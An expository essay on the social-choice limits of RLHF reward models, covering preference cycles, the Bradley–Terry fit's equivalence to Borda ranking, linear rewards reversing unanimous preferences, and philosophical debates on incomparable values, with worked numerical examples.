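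Cycles that survive in a large population must have another cause, such as blocs of people with systematically different priorities, like the three annotators in the loan example. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, from all possible mixtures. About 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. This is a better guide to lasting cycles than the theorem, though real populations need not be spread evenly over the possible mixtures. For example, two groups who rank everything in opposite orders never produce a cycle, because the larger group wins every vote.

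The result also depends on the number of responses. The theorem concerns whether one score can order every response without error. A set of 1,000 responses contains about 166 million triples, and one cycle among them is enough for a failure, though a reward could still agree with the majority on nearly every pair. Developers collect far fewer responses per prompt. InstructGPT's annotators ranked at most nine at a time, and for nine responses and three annotators with random rankings, the same argument guarantees only a 16% chance of a cycle. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from one person each, and one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. Such data would not reveal any circular preferences the wider public had about a prompt.

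### Cycles in actual judgements

Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real-world data. For reward models, what matters is how often cycles occur when people judge a language model's responses, and a large dataset does not necessarily show this. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but the paper tested only AI judges for cycles, not the human labels.

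Most of those labels could not have shown circular preferences. The largest source by far is a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, which counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences can never form a cycle. The community may well have circular preferences, but the site has already reduced its votes to a single number for each comment.

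The AI judges produced cycles. Among the triples of answers that Jahan and colleagues could test, GPT-4o's choices were circular in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. A judge that picked at random would produce cycles on a quarter of all triples. Its rate would be higher on the triples counted here, because the researchers excluded those whose first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle.

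These rates do not estimate how often human majorities cycle, because a Condorcet cycle comes from pooling people who are each consistent, whereas these cycles occur within one judge's verdicts. Some of them may come from the order in which the judge saw the answers. If a judge sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, and always picks the first answer, its verdicts form a cycle. Swapping the answers lowered agreement with the human labels by about two percentage points for Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4, the two models with high cycle rates, and barely changed it for GPT-4o.

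Cycles probably also arise when judges must choose between nearly equal responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were equal 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the responses side by side, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. Irrelevant features such as a confident tone often decided side-by-side verdicts. On a set of real chatbot conversations, rewriting the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of these verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Separate scoring also rules out cycles, for the same reason that Reddit scores do. That makes the judge consistent, but it isn't evidence that the preferences it stands in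 for were consistent.

Measuring how often people's majority preferences form a cycle would take more votes per pair than most projects collect. If opinion is evenly divided on three pairs and different people vote on each, the recorded majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. Even with ten votes per pair, an evenly divided population will produce a split of 7–3 or wider about a third of the time. A two-thirds majority is two standard errors from an even split only with about 36 votes, and a 60% majority only with about 100. A convincing measurement would need groups of that size to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, over many prompts.

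### Coarse features and fine ones

So far each response could take any reward, but a real reward model computes the reward from features, so two responses with identical features must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how changing the features affects cycles in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If A and C have identical features, the model's inputs no longer contain a cycle through A, B and C.

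Their measure is excess loss, the gap between the reward model's average penalty and that of an ideal predictor that knows the true vote share for every pair. For the three-annotator cycle this was 0.057. Write p for the true share on a pair, and p_φ for the average share over all the pairs that the features φ cannot distinguish from it. For any reward computed from those features,

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr))],

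where Δr is the difference in reward and KL is the same divergence as before, applied to two probabilities. The first term is the information that coarse features throw away. The second is the remaining mismatch between the averaged shares and the reward's predictions, which includes any inconsistency that a single scale cannot accommodate. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair in an indistinguishable group. Within the group, only the average share affects how well that prediction does, and no reward built on those features can do anything about the variation around the average.

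At one extreme, the features are identical for all responses, so every averaged share is 50%, equal rewards fit perfectly, and all the loss is in the first term. At the other, the features distinguish every response, so the first term is zero and any remaining loss comes from the single scale.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the same cycle of two-thirds majorities. They describe each response by two binary features, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so it must predict an even split between them, although only a third of annotators prefer A to C. It must also predict the same share for A and C against B. That share is 50%, the average of A's two-thirds of the votes against B and C's one-third. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but it still cannot represent the cycle on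 one scale. The table gives the loss in nats for each comparison between two different responses.

| | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Information lost | 0.057 | 0 |
| Inconsistency exposed | 0 | 0.057 |
| Excess loss | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With the richer features, the loss has moved from one row to the other and the total is unchanged. More generally, finer features can't increase the total loss of a fully fitted reward on the same population, provided the features are nested, as Dong and colleagues assume. Nested means that the finer features contain everything the coarser ones did, so any reward computed from the coarse features can also be computed from the fine ones, with the same predictions. Inconsistency can rise as the features become finer, but never by more than the loss of information falls. For a fully fitted reward, their decomposition therefore doesn't support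 the trade-off they describe, in which both the coarsest and the finest features can be worse than something in between.

Their case for a trade-off rests on a lower bound. For a margin δ, they prove that

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)·P,

where e is the average squared difference between the true and averaged shares, P is a weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 50% plus δ, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As the features become finer, e can only fall, while a floor under P rises. Two floors moving in opposite directions do not show that the total has a minimum between them, though, and the three-response example makes this plain. With δ set to one-sixth, the bound is 0.037 for the coarse features and 0.012 for the fine ones, yet the actual loss is 0.038 both times. (That is 0.057 times two-thirds, because the theorem draws responses at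 random and a third of the draws compare a response with itself.) The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the averaged shares. This restriction could make finer features worse by excluding rewards that the coarser ones allowed, but ordinary training doesn't impose it.

The experiments used three sets of human preferences. Jester contains ratings of jokes, which the researchers turned into pairwise comparisons. Sushi contains rankings of kinds of sushi. MT-Bench, the only one about language models, contains verdicts on chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations. The researchers converted each item into features with a pretrained text encoder, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not separate. On all three datasets, more dimensions reduced the loss of information but increased the inconsistency.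 The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions on Jester and Sushi, while Dong and colleagues write only that it "may be" on MT-Bench.

If the features were nested and the scores fully fitted, a minimum in the middle could not appear on the data used for fitting, so something else must have produced it. The fitting procedure took ever smaller steps and may have stopped short of the best scores. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, the policy was fixed in advance and never fitted to the comparisons. Real training also stops early, so developers might well see the same pattern, but that would be a reason to train longer or more carefully, not to prefer features that miss distinctions people care about.

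The rising inconsistency on these datasets also does not establish that people's majority preferences were circular, since the 60–60–60 example has a positive inconsistency cost and no cycle. Dong and colleagues do not report how many triples of MT-Bench responses formed cycles, which would have measured circularity in human judgements directly.

They also consider repeated training, in which developers fit a reward, sample more of the responses that score well, and then fit the reward again. Each round changes which responses the annotators compare. Cycles become more common if the high-scoring responses tend to belong to them and rarer if they don't, and the training objective favors neither outcome. In a simulation of ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose, while the part due to inconsistency rose for some feature sizes and fell for others.

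## What a single fitted reward does with disagreement

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, so it can contradict a majority preference even when majority preferences form no cycle. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in the 18th century, and reward models fitted to pooled comparisons share its strengths and known problems.

### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

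Suppose a developer knows P(y, z), the share of annotators who prefer y to z, for every pair of responses to a prompt, and can give each response any reward. Let D(z) be the proportion of sampled candidates that are z. If r(y) rises slightly, the average penalty changes in proportion to

Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)],

where the sum runs over all the candidates. At the best fit this must be zero for every response y, because otherwise a small change in r(y) would lower the penalty. So

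Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z).

The left side is the average vote share the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's Borda score. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result for training with hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They add a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation itself to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Direct preference optimisation follows the same rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct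 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the higher a response's Borda score, the more this method raises its probability relative to the reference model.

Suppose again that the loan responses are A (lend a little), B (refuse) and C (ask questions). 60% of annotators approve of a small loan and want a direct answer, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% oppose lending and rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 0.7. C wins 40% against A and nothing against B, for a score of 0.2. B scores highest, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

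The fitted rewards put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C.

| Pair | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for each response have the correct average (A's two average 60%), but all three predictions are wrong, and the one for A against B is on the wrong side of 50%. Training a policy then magnifies the error. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, a policy trained with β = 10 will produce B about 21 times as often as A.

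### How the choice of candidates changes the winner

If the developer had never sampled C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%, without any annotator changing their mind. Comparisons with C help B because everyone prefers B to C, whereas only 60% prefer A to C. By the formula above, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled candidates, and A comes first when C makes up less. Even unlimited votes would not remove this dependence, because it comes from D, the mix of candidates.

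The tipping point can be much lower than a fifth. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size disagree about two responses, and raising a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two.

They also tested how often this happens with realistic opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They treated the answer options as candidates and estimated how much each political group valued each one. Changing the mix of candidates could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. Half of the affected cases required moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the options were sampled evenly, "not too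 likely" came first, though every political group ranked it second or third. Shifting 20% of the probability put a different option on top. Rankings based on ordinary splits of opinion can therefore be sensitive to sampling, but respondents were describing themselves, not comparing a model's answers, so the rates may not carry over to reward models.

A language model's candidates are especially prone to this problem because many are near-copies of one another. Suppose the model writes A once, C once and four versions of B that differ only in wording, and annotators split evenly between those versions. A now wins, with a score of 0.583 against 0.567 for each version of B. The extra paraphrases remove B's lead because they add comparisons with A, most of which B loses, and make B's easy wins over C count for less, since C is now only a sixth of the candidates.

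Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025). Each response receives a weight equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Training then multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses. The four versions of B lie close together, so they split roughly the weight a single version would have had. If vote shares change smoothly as responses change, and training also penalizes large rewards, adding a near-copy barely alters the other rewards.

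With the remedy, the result no longer depends on the number of paraphrases, but it may depend instead on how the developer measures distance between responses. In the example, B wins if C's region fills more than a fifth of the space, and A wins if it fills less. Annotators' votes do not determine how large that region should be.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A's supporters could falsely claim to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a fifth of all annotators did so, B's score would fall below 0.6 and A would win. They would need to know roughly what the candidates were and how others would vote to do this deliberately.

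### Compromise and blandness

Some people would say that B should win the loan example, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of annotators rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, defenders of Borda's rule value its tendency to favour broadly acceptable options over polarising ones. Critics reply that it systematically favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

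Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of readers.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If readers choose according to the logistic formula, the medium summary has the highest Borda score and the lowest average utility, though it wins only 50.3% of the vote against either rival. It would also win by majority vote if readers always picked the summary they liked better, because two of the three groups would prefer medium to short and two would prefer medium to long. The complaint is therefore about any rule that counts votes without regard to how strongly people feel.

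### What votes leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10, the same stakes as in the earlier example of average welfare. Showing it then raises average utility by 1.2. But the reward is fitted only to the votes, which are 80% against showing it, so the answer without the grant scores about 1.39 higher. The votes and the fitted rewards would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

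In general, if annotators always choose what they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile, where each annotator's percentile is the share of candidates they like less, with ties counting half. When utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this gives extreme likes and dislikes less weight than averaging utilities would. That disadvantages the low-income students, but it also prevents a few people with very intense preferences from controlling the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

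They also trained a reward model on simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Responses below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number for every annotator. Responses from 0.8 upwards had a utility of twice their number for half the annotators and zero for the rest. Average utility therefore equalled the response's number, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda scores instead. The response at 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is 0.55, the same as that of the response at 0.45.

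Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The result does not cover unusual distributions. The grant example breaks the same-distribution condition because opinions vary much more about the grant information than about most other content.

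A fitted reward can fail to rank responses by their average value even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average. In the loan example, suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, and each majority prefers the response with the higher average, but the fitted reward still ranks B first.

### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal average utility

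Fitting the same votes differently would not solve the problem. If the low-income students gained 2 from the grant information instead of 10, its average effect would fall to −0.4 and the best answer would change, but every vote would stay the same. Any method that receives only the votes must give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited comparisons.

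People choose more consistently when they care more, so random variation in their choices reveals some information about intensity. Once the votes are pooled, though, that information is not enough to tell which response is better on average. An indifferent population splits 50–50, but so does one in which 20% prefer the first response by 10 units and 80% prefer the second by 0.51. Under the logistic formula, the 80% still choose the first response 37.5% of the time. In this divided population, the first response is better by about 1.6 units on average. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to continuous models of choice. Methods differ in their distortion, a ratio that measures how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case.

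Shirali and colleagues argue for aiming at the average because votes can reveal differences between one person's utilities but not their absolute level. Adding 5 to every utility of one group therefore leaves all its votes unchanged. This shift can change which response has the highest minimum or product of utilities across groups, but never which has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards pick the same response after every such shift. They treat the choice of weights as a social question and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

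### What two labels per person would add

The pooled vote share is an average of logistic curves, one for each type of annotator, and the Bradley–Terry model treats it as the logistic curve of the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues correct this with the next term of a Taylor expansion:

average of σ(g) ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) · Var(g),

where g is one annotator's reward gap and ḡ is the average gap. The variance measures how much annotators differ. Anonymous single labels do not reveal it, but pairs of labels from the same person do, because people with firm preferences repeat their choices more often than people who waver. People don't need to judge the same pair twice, since a model trained on two labels per person, from any two prompts, can learn to predict how likely one person is to make any two choices.

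Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with three types of user and 40 possible responses to each prompt. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version shifted towards the two responses with the highest average reward. The formula is less reliable when disagreement is very strong. For the population in which 20% prefer a response by 10 units, it predicts that the response gets about 1% of the vote, but the true share is 50%.

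According to Halpern and colleagues, other researchers have shown that two comparisons per annotator can identify the full mix of annotator types if rewards are linear in known features and some other conditions are met. Developers could then maximise whichever measure of welfare they chose. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also reveal more than asking them to choose between two, and how long they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel.

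Suppose instead that developers know everyone's type and collect a label from each type on every pair. They can then average the types' rewards, but training a policy directly on the labels can mean discarding most of them. With logistic choices, the odds that all types choose y rather than all choosing z are the product of their separate odds, which is exp(sum of their reward gaps). So the cases in which everyone agrees contain exactly the information needed to find the average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a policy directly on the labels and is guaranteed to find the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If ten types each chose independently between y and z with equal probability, only about 0.2% of the pairs would remain.

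In an experiment with a language model and three simulated types of user, Shirali and colleagues found that a reward model trained on labels all three types agreed on correctly ranked 93.9% of test pairs by average reward, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. The comparison favors their method because they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, whereas real annotators would have left many pairs without a usable label. They also suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This uses the disagreements too, but requires a separate model for each type.

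### What majority-vote labels do instead

When developers train on the majority's choice instead of the vote shares, every share becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the proportion of pairwise contests it wins. Ranking responses by this proportion is the Copeland rule. In the loan example, A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A response that beats every rival comes first under this rule, however often the developer samples each candidate.

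The rule achieves this by treating a 51% majority as if it were unanimous. It does not help the low-income students, who still lose the vote by 80 to 20. It also makes the size of the rewards arbitrary. When the majorities contain no cycle, widening the gaps between rewards always improves the fit, so the final gaps depend on when training stops or how heavily training penalises large rewards. Those gaps affect how strongly the policy favours the winning response.

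### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

When each response can take any reward, the fit satisfies unanimity, meaning that a response everyone prefers to another ranks above it. If every annotator prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when the model has to compute rewards from features.

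*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and assumes that each annotator's ranking also comes from such a sum. It proves that fitting the weights can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry penalty and a broad family of other convex penalties.

For example, suppose responses have two features, and each comparison is described by one response's features minus the other's. All annotators give the first feature a weight of 1, but 60% give the second a weight of 10 and 40% give it −10. The developer samples three pairs of responses equally often.

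- For a feature difference of (−1, 1), the first group's reward gap is −1 + 10 = 9 and the second's is −1 − 10 = −11, so 60% prefer the response.
- A difference of (1, 2) gives gaps of 21 and −19, so again 60% prefer it.
- With a difference of (0.05, 0), both gaps are 0.05, and everyone prefers it.

The best-fitting weights are about (−0.08, 0.26). The weight on the first feature is negative, even though every annotator values that feature. As a result, the unanimous pair gets a reward gap of about −0.004, and the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

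The two disputed pairs cause the reversal. Matching both 60% votes requires a reward gap of 0.41 for each pair, which only the weights (−0.14, 0.27) give. The unanimous pair pulls the first weight back up only weakly, because changing that weight by 1 changes the pair's reward gap by only 0.05. To make the first weight positive, the unanimous pair would have to appear about 2.4 times as often as each disputed pair.

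*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the general mechanism as a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a large penalty, so disputed pairs keep the weights small. The fit then uses those small weights to reduce the penalty as much as possible, which favours frequent comparisons and those with large feature differences. If a developer directly limits the size of the weights, the fit can reverse even a single annotator's preferences.

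This three-pair case is easier to construct than the one in the theorem. Its feature differences do not form a triangle, so the pairs involve at least four responses, and nobody compares the remaining pairs. Ge and colleagues show that missing comparisons are not the problem, using six responses and annotators who compare all 15 pairs. Three of the responses are near-copies of the other three, and everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but disputes over the other pairs determine the fitted weights. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that correcting it restores the result. With the printed weights of (1, 1), one group would prefer the original to the copy. A large enough weight on the second feature fixes this.

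Hollender and Kraiczy show that with complete comparisons, four responses, rather than six, are enough for a failure. Three responses with two features avoid this failure unless they lie on a line, because a weighted sum of the features can then produce any set of gaps between their rewards, and the fit behaves as if it were unrestricted.

When a developer asks for comparisons by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response can be better than another by all three principles and still get a lower fitted reward. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles as the voters in this way because many annotators rarely agree perfectly, so reversing their agreement may seem a minor risk.

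### Larger models, better data and other repairs

Unanimity can still fail when the reward function is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

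The proof fixes the model first and then builds a set of responses on which it fails, and larger models need larger sets. A polynomial of degree d requires d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. The construction for a network 1,000 units wide uses about 1.5 billion. For any fixed set of responses, a model flexible enough to give each one its own reward avoids the problem and ranks them by Borda score. So the theorem shows that every fixed model size fails on some data, but it gives little indication of how often large reward models fail on the data developers collect.

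Switching to majority labels does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that fitting linear rewards to majority choices recovers the majority ranking whenever some weighted sum can produce it. But they also prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimity. When no weighted sum satisfies every majority, the rule must overrule at least one, and that one may be unanimous, because a majority's direction is the same whether the vote was unanimous or close.

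Their solution fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the responses that some weighted sum could put there without breaking a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and matches the majority ranking when a weighted sum can produce it. The method requires the majority preference for every pair of responses and a list of all the unanimous pairs, both of which developers could only estimate from sparse comparisons.

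The method also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's reward and finding the smallest total correction that satisfies the required preferences. New responses have no correction, so they developed a second version that also reduces the errors the weighted sum makes without corrections. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

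Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity, even on pairs nobody compared, if feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two annotators have different priorities. In this symmetrical setting, with the size of the weights held fixed, an annotator's penalty depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and their own. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, turning the weights towards the agreed direction would lower every annotator's penalty, so the original fit could not have been the best one.

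Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference. Doing this in the three-pair case changes the fitted weights to about (1.28, 0.67).

| Feature difference | Actual share | Original fit | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 60% | 58% | 39% |
| (1, 2) | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| (0.05, 0) | 100% | 49.9% | 78% |

The fit now gets the unanimous pair right but reverses the 60% majority on the first pair. Three directions are far from uniform coverage, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fit can fail to follow majority preferences even with perfect coverage. They question whether this is a defect. If two groups had opposite priorities, following every majority would mean switching entirely to the other group's weights when one group's share fell from 51% to 49%. A developer might prefer something in between.

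Rescaling differences to equal length also gives a trivial difference between two paraphrases the same influence as a substantial difference between two answers, so careless votes on near-copies could affect the weights more. Covering every direction evenly is even harder, and might require developers to reweight comparisons or collect new ones.

### Why such training may still work

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2025) replies to these results. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, when a single annotator labels each comparison, RLHF follows majority preferences and ranks a response that beats all others first. This assumption is often realistic, as it was for most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

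The assumption helps because, with one vote per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so the Borda score is again the proportion of contests won, which is what the Copeland rule ranks by. But that single vote may differ from the majority of the population. If a different annotator labels each pair in the loan example, B wins both its contests 40% of the time and A wins both 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and the three responses tie. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will also tend to average these single votes back into vote shares, which would restore the Borda ranking. Xiao and co-authors also propose a version of the loss that uses majority choices and implements the Copeland rule, but Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this analysis lets each response have any reward, so it does not address the failures of linear models.

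A simpler explanation for RLHF's practical success may be the tasks developers have used it on. Halpern and colleagues write that scalar rewards have worked well where evaluators largely agree, and on such tasks the Borda score, the majority vote and average utility will usually favour the same response.

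## Whether values form a single scale

Combining annotators' judgements into one score assumes that each annotator judges responses on a single scale. But even a single careful annotator may be unable to say which of two responses is better, and economists and philosophers disagree about what that inability means.

### What a numerical scale requires

Any two numbers can be compared, so a score can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete, meaning that for any two responses, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. The preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. For a finite set of responses, these two conditions are enough, because the responses can be ranked and scored in that order, with ties scored equally.

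The two conditions may not be enough when options vary continuously, as amounts of money do. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a further condition, continuity, solves the problem. Roughly, if A is better than B, then anything close enough to A must also be better than B. A strict priority breaks this condition. Suppose someone ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties, with both on continuous scales. Each level of safety would need its own interval of scores to separate more helpful responses from less helpful ones, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so not every level of safety can have its own interval.

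A single numerical score can represent any complete and transitive ranking of language models' responses, because each response is a finite string from a finite vocabulary. For example, if safety and helpfulness are whole-number grades from 0 to 10, the score 11 × safety + helpfulness always ranks the safer response higher and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

A policy, however, is a gamble over responses, and ranking gambles by their average score requires stronger conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified these conditions in the 1940s, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates them. Preferences between gambles must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, never changes which one the person prefers. Continuity for gambles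 requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These mixtures determine the spacing of the scale. Suppose an annotator ranks the loan responses C, A, B, and finds A exactly as good as a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of B. If C has a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, A must have a utility of 0.7. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but once they are set, the annotator's preferences determine every other utility.

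Strict priorities fail this test even with whole-number grades. If the score is 11 × safety + helpfulness, a 1% risk of losing one safety grade lowers the expected score by 0.11 points, while one extra grade of helpfulness raises it by 1. Someone who gives safety absolute priority would refuse that trade. A larger multiplier would only reduce the maximum risk at which the trade still raises the expected score.

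### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness is the most disputed of these conditions. Bowling and colleagues distinguish having no preference from being indifferent, as when someone judges that an apple and a banana would be equally satisfying. A score can represent indifference with a tie.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that some pairs are neither ranked nor tied. Suppose an annotator compares two replies about the father's loan. The frank one warns that he will probably never repay it, and the comforting one helps the user feel less guilty. She can't say that either is better. Adding a useful phone number to the frank reply clearly improves it, so if the original two were equally good, the improved reply would be better than the comforting one. She still can't say that it is, so the original two weren't equally good.

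In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incomparability. He gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. On his view, neither career is better and they aren't equal, so reason allows the person to choose either. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that such options are comparable through a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better, worse and equal. Her example starts with Mozart and a talentless sculptor, who was clearly less creative. Suppose the sculptor improves in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Since neither seems more creative and they don't seem equal, she concludes that they are on a par. Critics answer that the same kind of reasoning would show that removing grains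 one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

A simpler explanation is that the annotator doesn't know which reply is better. If they think the comforting reply could be anywhere from ten points worse to ten points better than its rival, a one-point improvement to the rival won't tell them which is better, even though a correct ranking exists. Chang responds that we can have the same difficulty comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea we have just drunk, when it is hard to see what relevant fact we could be missing.

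John Broome argued in 1997 that the comparison is vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. As the comforting reply improves, it goes from clearly worse than the frank one to clearly better, with a zone in between where neither description is clearly true or false. On one common theory of vagueness, each acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, so one person has many scales. A comparison is definitely true only if all those rankings agree.

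A reward model trained on forced choices can fail to capture all of this. Suppose the annotator picks the improved frank reply over the original 95% of the time, but picks each option half the time whenever the comforting reply is one of them. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that she picks the improved reply over the original only 79% of the time. It also predicts that she picks the improved reply over the comforting one 66% of the time, which implies a preference she doesn't have. These choices wouldn't prove that the replies are incomparable, though, because a passing mood that affected her view of both frank replies equally could produce the same percentages.

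Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that incomplete preferences are real, citing experiments that found them. They give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. One might object that incomplete preferences are irrational because they can be exploited. The annotator could swap the improved frank reply for the comforting one, then the comforting one for the original frank reply. She would end up with a worse reply than she started with, even though she considered neither swap a change for the worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. This requires her to remember past offers, but not to complete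 her ranking.

### Several scales for one person

Without completeness, much of the mathematics survives. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences satisfying the other conditions can be represented by a set of utility functions, U. In symbols, gamble p is at least as good as gamble q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

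where E_p[u] is the average utility of p according to u. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference between the gambles.

For a finite set of outcomes, the reasoning is geometric. Independence means that the preference between two gambles depends only on the difference in the probabilities they give each outcome. Transitivity means that adding two improvements gives another improvement, so the improvements form a convex cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space is defined by one number per outcome, and those numbers are a utility function.

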